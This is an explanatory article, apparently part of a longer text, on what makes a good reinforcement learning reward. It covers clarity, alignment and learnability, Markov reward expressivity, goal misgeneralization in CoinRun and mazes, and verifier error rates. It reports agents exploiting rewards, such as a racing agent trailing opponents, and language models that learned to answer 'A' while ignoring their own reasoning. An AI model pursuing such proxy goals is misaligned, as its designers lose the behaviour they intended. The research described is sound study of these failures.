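# Criteria for a good reward signal in reinforcement learning

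## What a reward signal is and what the three criteria ask of it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error, without being shown the correct actions. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number after each action or at the end of an attempt. That number is the reward signal, and the rule that produces it is the reward function. A learning algorithm changes the agent's behaviour in whatever direction seems to increase the total reward. Researchers have used this method to train programs that beat champions at Go and at simulated motor racing, and it is now a standard stage in training language models to solve mathematics problems and write code.

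The reward function is a very small part of a reinforcement learning system, but it has a very large effect. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from a reward of +1 per win and −1 per loss. Swapping the two signs would make the same training produce an expert at losing. The essay also criticises the way a 300-page textbook will spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it. The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018), gives the question slightly more space, with about three pages near the end and some advice in an early chapter.

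### A corridor with a goal at its end

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. It starts on square 1 and moves one square left or right at each step. A move left from square 1 leaves it where it is. Entering square 5, the goal, earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt. Every other step earns 0.

The state is the square the agent is on, and the actions are left and right. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin at every step. One complete attempt is called a rollout, or an episode in textbooks.

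The algorithm tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a rollout. Designers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, the straight walk reaches the goal on its fourth step, so its return is 0.9³, or 0.729. The coin-tossing policy needs 20 steps on average, and a rollout of exactly that length returns 0.9¹⁹, about 0.135. Without the discount (γ = 1), every rollout that reaches the goal returns 1, however long it took. In an exercise from Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a maze-running robot +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot does not get any better at escaping. The designer has not really communicated what the robot should achieve, because a slow escape scores as well as a quick one. The usual reward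 in mazes is −1 for every step before the escape, which gives the quickest route the highest return.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. For "always go right", squares 1 to 4 have values of 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Entering square 3 gives no reward, but the square has a value of 0.9 because the goal is near. The designer chooses the rewards, and the values then follow from the rewards, the environment and the policy together. A variant in Sutton and Barto's textbook shows how values depend on the policy. The agent starts in the middle of five squares, with an exit at each end, and tosses a coin to decide whether to move left or right. Only the right-hand exit gives a reward, which is 1. With no discount, the values from left to right are 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6 and 5/6, which are the chances of leaving on the right from each square.

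*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) uses a longer corridor, with sixty squares and a discount of 0.95. From the first square, a reward of 1 at the far end is worth only about 0.05, even to an agent that walks straight there.

### How algorithms use the reward

Most algorithms belong to one of two families. Value-learning methods keep a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, and mostly pick the action with the best estimate. The classic example is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. After every step it corrects the estimate Q for the state S and the action A that the agent has just taken:

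Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [ R + γ maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A) ]

R is the reward from that step, S′ is the new state, and maxₐ takes the highest estimate among the actions available there. The term in brackets is the new estimate of the step's value minus the old one, and the step size α sets how much of that difference is added to the old estimate.

In the corridor, every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.5. During the first rollout, nothing changes until the agent steps from square 4 into the goal, when Q(4, right) rises to 0.5. In the second rollout, the step from square 3 leads to square 4, which now has an estimate of 0.5, so Q(3, right) rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. If the agent walks straight every time, the updates reach one square further back from the goal with each rollout, and the estimate at square 1 first changes in the fourth.

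Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The policy has parameters θ (in a neural network, the weights), and the simplest algorithm of this family, REINFORCE, waits for the end of a rollout and then makes the following change for each action A that the agent took in a state S:

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ ln π(A | S, θ)

Here π(A | S, θ) is the probability the policy gave to the action, and ∇ ln π points in the direction that raises this probability fastest. G is the return from that step onwards. The baseline b is a typical return to compare G with, though the simplest version of the algorithm sets it to 0. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage, G − b, is positive and less likely if it is negative.

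Suppose the corridor policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of stepping right, and the probability of stepping right starts at 0.50. After a straight walk with G = 1, b = 0 and α = 0.1, each of the four steps adds about 0.05 to the parameter, and together they raise the probability to about 0.55. A rollout that runs out of time before reaching the goal has a return of 0 and leaves the parameter unchanged.

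A baseline that does not depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged but can greatly reduce noise. Sutton and Barto show that REINFORCE learns much faster with a baseline on a small corridor task they designed.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout is a complete answer, which typically gets one reward at the end. Here the now common baseline is a group average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from 2024, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward r with the rest:

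advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Group-relative methods don't require training a separate network to estimate values, as *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) explains. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes them as dominant in training language models on checkable tasks. In an example from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), four answers with rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 get advantages of 1, −1, 1, −1, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If all four rewards are equal, all four advantages are zero.

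### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and where they come from

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero or some other constant for nearly everything the agent does and differs only on a rare outcome such as full success. A dense reward varies at many steps or gives partial credit, so most attempts give the agent some information. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, learned from a sparse reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the game ended. Researchers teaching a robot to walk have used a dense reward proportional to its forward motion at each time step.

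The definition depends on whether the reward differs, not on whether it is zero. A reward of −1 per step is never zero, yet any two rollouts that fail after the same number of steps receive the same total. Q-learning can still learn something from this reward. Sowerby and colleagues explain that if all value estimates start at 0, each action the agent has tried soon looks worse than those it hasn't, so the agent keeps trying new ones. REINFORCE without a baseline has no such estimates to steer it toward untried actions. How much an agent can learn from a reward therefore depends partly on its learning algorithm.

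In a game or a simulated corridor, a few lines of code compute the reward, but a language model's answer needs some kind of judge. One kind is a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. In the usual form, which *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) sets out, the reward is 1 if the answer matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the verifier is typically a set of unit tests, which run the program and compare its output with the expected output. This approach is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Soft-SVeRL* describes such rewards as reliable and not directly open to manipulation by the policy. That is a fair description of the comparison itself, but less fair when the comparison covers only part of the attempt. In the arithmetic tasks of *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the verifier checks only the final answer, so a sound derivation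 and a lucky guess both earn 1.

Many qualities, such as whether a reply is helpful, have no checker. For these, developers train a learned reward model, a network that learns from pairs of outputs labelled with the one people preferred and then scores new outputs. *Spatial-Zero* (2026) contrasts RLVR's objective checks with both learned reward models and direct human judgement. Nobody chooses a learned reward model's scores, and it can be hard to say what they reward. The AI newsletter Turing Post describes an experiment by the researcher Nathan Lambert in which an off-the-shelf reward model gave "I love to walk the dog" a score of 2.305. Adding a comma and the word "what" lowered the score to −0.201, and completing the question ("what do you like?") raised it to 1.298.

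### What to put into a reward, and what to leave out

The reward hypothesis, which Sutton put forward in 2004, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. The survey *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what one counts as a goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) works out the conditions that goals have to meet for the hypothesis to hold, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel et al., 2021) identifies tasks that no reward of the standard kind can express. Even where the hypothesis holds, it implies only that a suitable reward function exists, so the designer still has to find it and the agent still has to learn from it.

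Sutton and Barto advise designers to use the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning, because if it is also rewarded for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture pieces and lose the game. A designer who knows something useful about how to win can build that knowledge into the initial policy or the initial value estimates instead.

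Suppose the designer of the corridor tries to help the agent by adding a reward of 1 for every step to the right, on top of the 1 for reaching the goal. With γ = 0.9, walking straight to the goal now returns about 4.17. Moving back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever returns about 5.26, since every second step is to the right and the rollout never ends, so the best policy under the new reward never reaches the goal.

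Near the end of the book, though, Sutton and Barto say that success depends on how well the reward frames the designer's goal and how well it assesses progress towards that goal. The second criterion is hard to reconcile with their advice to reward a chess program only for winning, because that reward registers no progress until the program wins a game. Rewarding progress earlier would require assumptions about how to win.

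### The three criteria

The criteria of clarity, alignment and learnability come from the same 2025 Turing Post article that describes Lambert's experiment. In the article, a clear reward is unambiguous, "so the agent consistently understands what constitutes success". An aligned reward should "faithfully represent the human values and true goals behind the objective", rather than whatever metric is easiest to log. A learnable reward arrives "frequently and informatively enough during training", because an agent learns nothing from even a perfect reward if it never receives it.

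The article describes the list as partly based on Sutton and Barto. The closest match in the book is the pair of demands just mentioned. Framing the goal covers both clarity and alignment, and assessing progress roughly corresponds to learnability. The list is therefore a practitioner's summary. No theorem shows that the three criteria are sufficient or independent, and in practice they overlap. The maze robot's failure could count as a clarity problem, because the reward leaves speed out, or as an alignment problem, because the designer wanted speed and the reward does not favour it. The list is useful because an agent that fails to do what its designer wanted looks much the same from outside whichever criterion the reward fails to meet, but each failure needs a different repair.

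Reward design researchers have proposed their own criteria, with stricter definitions. Sowerby and colleagues use two. A reward function is correct if the policy that maximises it is the designer's target policy, and one correct reward function is better than another if the agent learns faster from it. They generated about ten million random reward functions for a small grid with a goal and a patch of lava, and about 5,000 (0.05%) were correct. They then ran Q-learning on each correct one for 10,000 steps and found large differences in how quickly the agent's preferred actions came to match the target. This is good evidence that correctness and learning speed are separate properties, though it comes only from a toy world and mostly from one algorithm.

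Devidze (2024) uses invariance, interpretability and informativeness as the three criteria in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Invariance means that any policy that is optimal under the redesigned reward is also optimal under the original one. Informativeness is close to learnability. Interpretability is how easily people can read and debug the reward, which is related to clarity but has a different audience. Devidze uses sparseness as a proxy for it and notes that it usually conflicts with informativeness.

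Both lists take for granted the hardest part of alignment, which is specifying what people want. Sowerby and colleagues start from a target policy, and Devidze starts from an original reward that is already right. A designer who could write down the target policy for a household robot would have little need for reinforcement learning. The newsletter's list is vaguer, but it includes whether the starting point matches what people want.

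Each criterion can fail at a different step between what the designer wants and a change in the agent's behaviour. Alignment fails when the reward function does not match what the designer wants. Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, recounts how Sony's researchers trained an agent to race in the game Gran Turismo with a reward for progress around the track. When an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect progress without risking a collision. The researchers wanted the agent to win, so they had to add a reward for overtaking. Sometimes the mismatch arises because the reward function cannot observe what the designer cares about. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* compares a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds terrible. They are the same penalty, because the reward function can only respond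 to lies that somebody detects.

A reward signal lacks clarity when it conveys the designer's goal to the agent ambiguously or inaccurately. For example, "win the game" is an incomplete specification for Go because, as Mathewson points out, the rule sets people play by differ in rare cases on how to score a finished game. Computer Go therefore uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, under which a program can score any position. In the corridor, a faulty sensor on square 5 that sometimes registers an arrival when nobody is there would also make the reward unclear, even though the designer chose the right goal.

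Learnability fails at the last stage, between the reward and the update. Even when the goal is right and the reward is unambiguous, the agent may hardly ever receive the reward, or may receive it in a form that the algorithm cannot use. OpenAI trained its agents for the team video game Dota 2 with a weighted mixture of many signals from the game. Mathewson quotes the team's report that a trial with a reward only for winning and losing trained about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while in the middle. Lengthening the corridor also makes the reward harder to reach, even though the reward function stays the same. With five squares, an agent that chooses its direction by tossing a coin at every step finds the goal after 20 steps on average. With sixty squares it needs 3,540, and if the designer stops each rollout after a hundred steps, it will practically never get there.

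## Clarity: saying without ambiguity what counts as success

A reward can leave the goal unclear even when nobody makes a mistake in computing it. For some tasks, no reward of the usual kind exists. Other tasks have a perfectly good reward, but in every situation the agent meets during training a different goal would earn just as much, so the rewards do not settle which goal the designer meant. (Rewards that are sometimes given in error are a separate problem, and the next section covers them.)

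### Tasks that no ordinary reward can express

Most reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, one that depends only on the current state, the action and the state that follows. Whatever happened earlier makes no difference to it. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a designer called Alice knows what task she wants done and has to turn it into a Markov reward for an agent called Bob. She can describe the task in any of three ways:

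- a set of acceptable policies, in which case the reward must make all of them optimal and every other policy worse;
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked;
- a ranking of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For example, Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

The paper's main theorem is that each kind of description includes tasks that no Markov reward can convey.

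An example with two states, left and right, and two actions, 1 and 2, is enough to prove it. The agent starts on the left, and every action moves it to the other state, so it alternates forever. The task is to choose a different action in each state. Alice therefore accepts the policy 12, which takes action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right, and its reverse, 21. She rejects 11 and 22.

Now let the reward on the left be a for action 1 and b for action 2, and let the reward on the right be c for action 1 and d for action 2. Leaving out a factor that all four share, the values of the policies from the starting state are:

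V(12) = a + γd

V(21) = b + γc

V(11) = a + γc

V(22) = b + γd

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. The acceptable policies therefore can't both be better than both of the others, whatever numbers Alice picks. If she makes 12 and 21 both optimal, all four policies tie. For the same reason, no reward can express a ranking of policies with 12 and 21 at the top, or the same ranking of the corresponding two-step trajectories. The paper shows that no choice of discount or rule for moving between the states would make the task expressible.

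A Markov reward in one state can't depend on what the agent did in another. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) turns this into an exact test. A set of policies is the optimal set for some Markov reward if and only if the designer could describe it by listing the permitted actions in each state, with every combination of permitted actions being acceptable. When such a list exists, the reward can be 0 for a permitted action and −1 for any other. "Always move in the same direction" fails the test because the list would have to permit both north and east in every state, so a zigzag would score as well as a straight line. Tasks that require randomness also fail. No Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because playing rock every time would score just as well.

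*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* measures how often a set of acceptable policies has no suitable reward in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. The experiment used 200 random sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the policies in a set became less alike. Designers don't pick their tasks at random, though, so these results are weak evidence of how often real tasks have this problem.

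The paper also gives an algorithm that takes a full description of a small environment and a task, and either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem. But the designer has to know the environment exactly, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and still have no single reward that works in both.

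A designer who is mistaken about the environment faces a similar difficulty. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe an agent with two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and a supervisor who has mixed them up. The agent cannot act again afterwards, so the reward has to be given for pressing a switch. Any reward that looks right to the supervisor therefore sends the agent to the unsafe state.

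### What the reward hypothesis requires

To find out when reward can capture any goal, as the reward hypothesis claims, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* replaces "goals" with something more precise: preferences between histories, which are records of everything the agent observed and did, and between gambles over histories. A Markov reward can reproduce such preferences exactly when they satisfy five axioms. The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, from von Neumann and Morgenstern:

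- Completeness: given any two gambles, the designer prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: the preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

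These four are enough to give every history h a utility u(h). The designer could then reward each step with the change in utility it brings, but that reward may depend on the entire history. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes this dependence. Written in terms of utility, it requires that for any opening step t and any two continuations A and B,

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)]

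where γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step. An opening step can shrink the difference between two continuations, or wipe it out, but it can't reverse it. "Choose differently in the two states" needs a reversal. After action 1 on the left, action 2 is the better continuation on the right, and after action 2 on the left it is the worse one.

Some ordinary goals break the axioms. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest average earnings it can get while keeping average energy use under a limit. It prefers a modest plan within the limit to a lucrative plan that exceeds it. But if each plan is mixed half and half with a third plan that uses hardly any energy, so that both mixtures stay under the limit, the company prefers the mixture with the lucrative plan. The independence axiom forbids this kind of reversal. The company could instead penalize the agent for each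 unit of energy, which would satisfy the axioms but is in general a different goal.

Risk aversion can break the fifth axiom. In an example from the paper, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and a further 1. If the designer dislikes variation in the total strongly enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. This is "choose differently" again, except that the first choice is random.

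Memory solves both problems. If the state records the earlier event, a Markov reward on the enlarged state can depend on it. A tidy way to do this is with a reward machine, a small automaton that changes state when certain events happen and whose state helps determine the reward. In the two-state example, the machine stores the last action on the left and gives a reward of 1 when the action on the right differs from it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that reward machines can express this task and that Markov rewards on the original states can't.

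Linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "eventually reach A", can express it too. But the logic can't express everything a reward can. If the environment and the policies involve no chance, each policy either satisfies a formula or doesn't, so a formula can't rank three policies as good, better and best, which an ordinary reward can do easily.

Adding memory gives the agent more states to learn about, and their number grows quickly with the length of the relevant history. But a language model's state already includes all the text so far, so the two-state problem does not arise within a single answer. The limit on randomness still applies. If several answers are equally good, a reward on individual answers can't make an even mix of them the only optimum, because always giving the same one earns as much.

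Limited expressivity is a constraint, but a designer can often get around it by enlarging the state. The rest of this section covers a problem that is harder to notice because it arises with rewards that are easy to write down.

### When a rival goal earns the same reward

In the five-square corridor, the goal is always on square 5, so an agent that learns "go right" earns as much reward as one that learns "find the goal". Nothing in training would reveal which rule the agent had learned, and the difference would matter only if someone moved the goal.

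In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. It gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers trained the agents for 200 million time steps on 100,000 different levels, so an agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

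This is called goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it in *Goal Misgeneralization* as occurring when a system could achieve the intended goal in a new situation, but its behaviour there fits some other goal instead. "Could achieve" means roughly that a little more training would be enough. This condition distinguishes the CoinRun agent from one that breaks down. The definition requires only that the system's behaviour is consistent with a goal, not that the system represents one internally.

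An agent that runs to the right will often touch the coin by accident, so a fair test needs a comparison. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from avoiding monsters and holes better. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that making the coin invisible hardly changed their agent's reward.

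The agent's real target wasn't obvious even to the people who trained it, because its behaviour fitted both "run to the wall" and "go right". To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the agent could pass through the end wall, and it went through all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the agent that estimates values gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference to them, so one training run had produced two different wrong targets in the same agent.

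In another of their experiments, the agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem. The agent went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had generalised by colour and not by shape. It is hard to call this a mistake, because the training rewards fitted both goals and gave the agent no way to learn whether colour or shape mattered to the designer.

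An agent can learn a rival goal even if that goal doesn't match the reward perfectly. In a maze with keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests, each of which used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited how many chests the agent could open. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. The researchers suggest that agents tend to learn rival goals that are simpler than the intended one or that they encounter more often, and here the agent came across keys more often than it earned rewards.

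### How many training situations have to separate the goals

The obvious fix is to train the agent in some situations where pursuing the rival goal doesn't earn the reward. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of each level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere.

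Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show why a few such levels may not be enough. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the two goals. A policy that pursues the rival goal is optimal on all the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best possible, or at most 0.01 below if α is 1%. Training never reaches the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, the result can still be the rival policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen; whether it does depends on the learner.

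The 2% in CoinRun is not a general rule, because the share of levels needed to separate the intended goal from a rival goal varies by task. Researchers trained agents in grid mazes where a mouse had to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the agents headed for the corner until roughly 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. The keys-and-chests task also needed about 10%. When the rival goal was a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough.

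They also tested making rare levels count for more by training repeatedly on the levels where the policy has the highest regret. The regret of a policy on a level is the best achievable return minus the return the policy gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so training concentrates on the levels that expose the wrong goal. In theory, a policy that gets within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels.

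In the cheese maze, every regret-based method tested succeeded when 1% of training levels separated the goals. The most capable version succeeded in all three tasks with as few as 0.001%, but it relied on a separate program that calculated the best achievable return on each level. Versions that estimated this return from the agent's own attempts were less reliable, and one did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. The method also needs a way to find or create levels that separate the goals, and a reward that is correct on those levels.

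If training contains no such levels, the missing information must come from another source. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that produced two candidate reward functions from unrewarded footage of the new levels, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the end. A person looked at an example image for each and picked the coin. After further training on the chosen candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that pursued the average of the two candidates without the person's choice. This is modest evidence, since the algorithm is proprietary and the paper tests it on only one game, but it shows that a person may need to supply little extra information once the candidates are explicit.

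### The same failure in language models

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar, 2026) describes a version of CoinRun for language models. The researchers turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions and made option A correct throughout the training set. They rewarded models for choosing the correct letter and using the right format. Every reward was accurate, but "solve the problem" and "answer A" earned the same reward. They trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families with GRPO, then tested them on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

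After this training, the Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters chose A about 99% of the time and answered about 26% of the questions correctly, roughly what guessing would achieve. The same model trained on shuffled options answered about 67% correctly. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, fell from 82% to 31%.

The models hadn't necessarily lost the ability to do the mathematics, since some worked out the right number and then chose A anyway. How often this happened is unclear. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a simple check for the correct number in the reasoning found this in 19% of answers, while a language model acting as judge found it in 66%. On either measure, the model resembles the CoinRun agent, which could still dodge obstacles but ran past the coin.

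The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the small Qwen2.5 model chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after ordinary training. Correcting the reward's ambiguity afterwards doesn't reliably undo the habit. Another 200 training steps with shuffled options restored some models, but in two of its three runs, the small Qwen2.5 model still chose A for about 84% of the MMLU questions.

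Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly didn't adopt the shortcut and kept solving the problems. The largest had 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than today's leading models have. The training may also have made the shortcut easier to find, because it began with a stage in which the models had to answer with only a letter and couldn't write out any reasoning. A training set in which the answer is always A is an extreme case that a developer would soon notice. The experiment shows that accurate rewards can teach a language model the wrong goal, but not how often this happens in practice.

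Ambiguous examples in a prompt can have a similar effect without any reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. Each example had two unknowns, and the model was supposed to request their values before answering. When they gave it 6 + 2, it responded "What's 6?" The instructions were to give the answer once all the values were known, but every example also fitted the rule "ask at least one question first".

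### Whether the reward is to blame

One can object that the reward is not at fault here. The CoinRun reward is for getting the coin, which is what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from a badly specified reward. An agent that exploits a bad reward scores highly on it, whereas the CoinRun agent scores poorly on its training reward in the new levels. Moving a few coins fixed the problem without any change to the reward function. On this view, the fault lies in the training data, or in a learner that prefers simple rules.

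There is good evidence that the learner matters. Mishra and colleagues gave all their models the same questions and the same reward function, and some learned mathematics while others learned to answer A. Shah and colleagues describe a case where the training data did contain the necessary information. Their agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. They trained it on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, it kept favoring shields over apples after the monsters were gone, even though it had earned rewards for apples throughout training and never for shields. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps didn't have this problem.

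The objection is right about the reward function. But the agent never receives the reward function, only the numbers it produces in the situations that come up in training. Shah and colleagues call this feedback underspecified, as opposed to incorrect, and that seems the right description. So clarity can't be judged from the formula alone. It depends on the formula together with the training situations, and the repair may well be to change the situations and leave the formula as it is. (Whether the formula favours the right behaviour in the first place is a question of alignment.)

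This suggests that designers can check a reward for ambiguity before training by working out how much reward rival goals would earn. In the original CoinRun levels, "go right" earns as much as "get the coin". Suppose 2% of the levels have the coin in a random place, and an agent that runs right still picks it up by accident in 59% of those, as in Armstrong and colleagues' test. On average, that agent would earn about 0.08 points out of 10 less than one that always gets the coin. This difference was apparently enough to teach the intended goal in CoinRun, but a similar share of levels where the goals differed was not enough in the cheese maze. The calculation can therefore show that a reward is ambiguous, but it can't prove that the reward is clear enough.

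The check also covers only the rival goals someone thinks of. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a woman's social life before the Covid-19 pandemic, when she usually met her friends in restaurants. The goals "book a restaurant" and "arrange the kind of meeting she prefers" would have earned the same approval every time, and few designers in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

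## Clarity: rewards that are sometimes given in error

Every reward in the CoinRun and multiple-choice experiments was accurate, but most real verifiers make mistakes. A program that compares answers as text may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2", and code with a bug will pass any set of unit tests that doesn't trigger the bug. The agent can't distinguish a mistaken reward from a deserved one, so both change its behaviour in the same way.

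The false positive rate, f₊, is the share of failed attempts that the verifier rewards, and the false negative rate, f₋, is the share of successful attempts that it does not reward.

### How errors change the expected reward

Let r* be the reward that a perfect verifier would give, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and let r be the reward the agent actually gets. A failed attempt earns f₊ on average and a successful one earns 1 − f₋. One formula covers both cases:

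E[r | r*] = f₊ + J r*, where J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

J is Youden's index, which is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that guesses at random and −1 for one that is always wrong. The formula assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt was correct.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that the group baseline removes the constant f₊. If the policy succeeds with probability p, the average reward is f₊ + Jp. Subtracting this from a response's expected reward, f₊ + Jr*, leaves J(r* − p), which is J times the advantage a perfect verifier would have produced. So as long as J is positive, random errors shrink the average update but don't reverse it.

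Suppose the success rate is 2%, the false positive rate is 5% and the false negative rate is 10%. Out of 1,000 rollouts, 20 are correct and the verifier rewards 18 of them. It also rewards 49 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 18 of the 67 rewarded rollouts, about 27%, are correct.

An agent can still learn from these rewards, because a correct rollout earns the reward 90% of the time and a wrong one only 5% of the time. The average reward is 0.067, so a correct rollout has an average advantage of +0.833 and a wrong one −0.017. If the errors are random, every kind of wrong answer is rewarded at the same 5% rate, so on average each becomes slightly less likely while correct answers become more likely. The proportion of rewards that go to correct answers therefore rises without any change to the verifier, reaching about 95% at a success rate of 50%.

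The averages hide a lot of noise. With eight rollouts per group, about 29% of groups would contain mistaken rewards and no deserved ones, and only about 14% would contain a deserved reward. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors raise from 0.14 to 0.25 in this example. The average gap in advantage between correct and wrong rollouts therefore falls from 7.1 to 3.4, making the signal less than half as strong as it would be with a perfect verifier, even though J is still 0.85.

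### What happens when J is zero or negative

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, ask whether errors only slow learning down or also change where it ends up. In the simplest version of their model, every answer to a prompt is either good or bad, and GRPO changes the success rate p as follows:

dp/dt = η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, errors included. Everything except J is positive while p is between 0 and 1, so the success rate climbs towards 1 if J is positive, falls towards 0 if J is negative, and has no systematic change if J is zero. In this model, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same success rate as training with a perfect verifier, but takes longer.

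This changes if the developer adds a KL penalty, a common term that pulls the policy back towards its starting point. The success rate then settles at an intermediate level that depends on J, so a less accurate verifier leads to a worse final policy however long training lasts.

To test the model, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems at the first attempt. The results after training are averages over five runs:

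| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at J = 0 is clear. The evidence that errors affect only the speed of learning is weaker, because the runs stopped after 1,410 steps with the noisier ones still behind. The loss at J = −0.1 is also surprisingly large for a value so close to zero. Rad and colleagues suggest that the model may have started writing answers that exceeded the length limit. The training software scored those as failures, which would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

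The two settings with J = 0.3 differ because of σ. If every problem had the base model's average success rate, σ would be about 0.44 with the false positives and 0.19 with the false negatives. The initial update would then be more than twice as large with only false negatives, even though J is the same.

### Why a coin-toss verifier can still seem to teach

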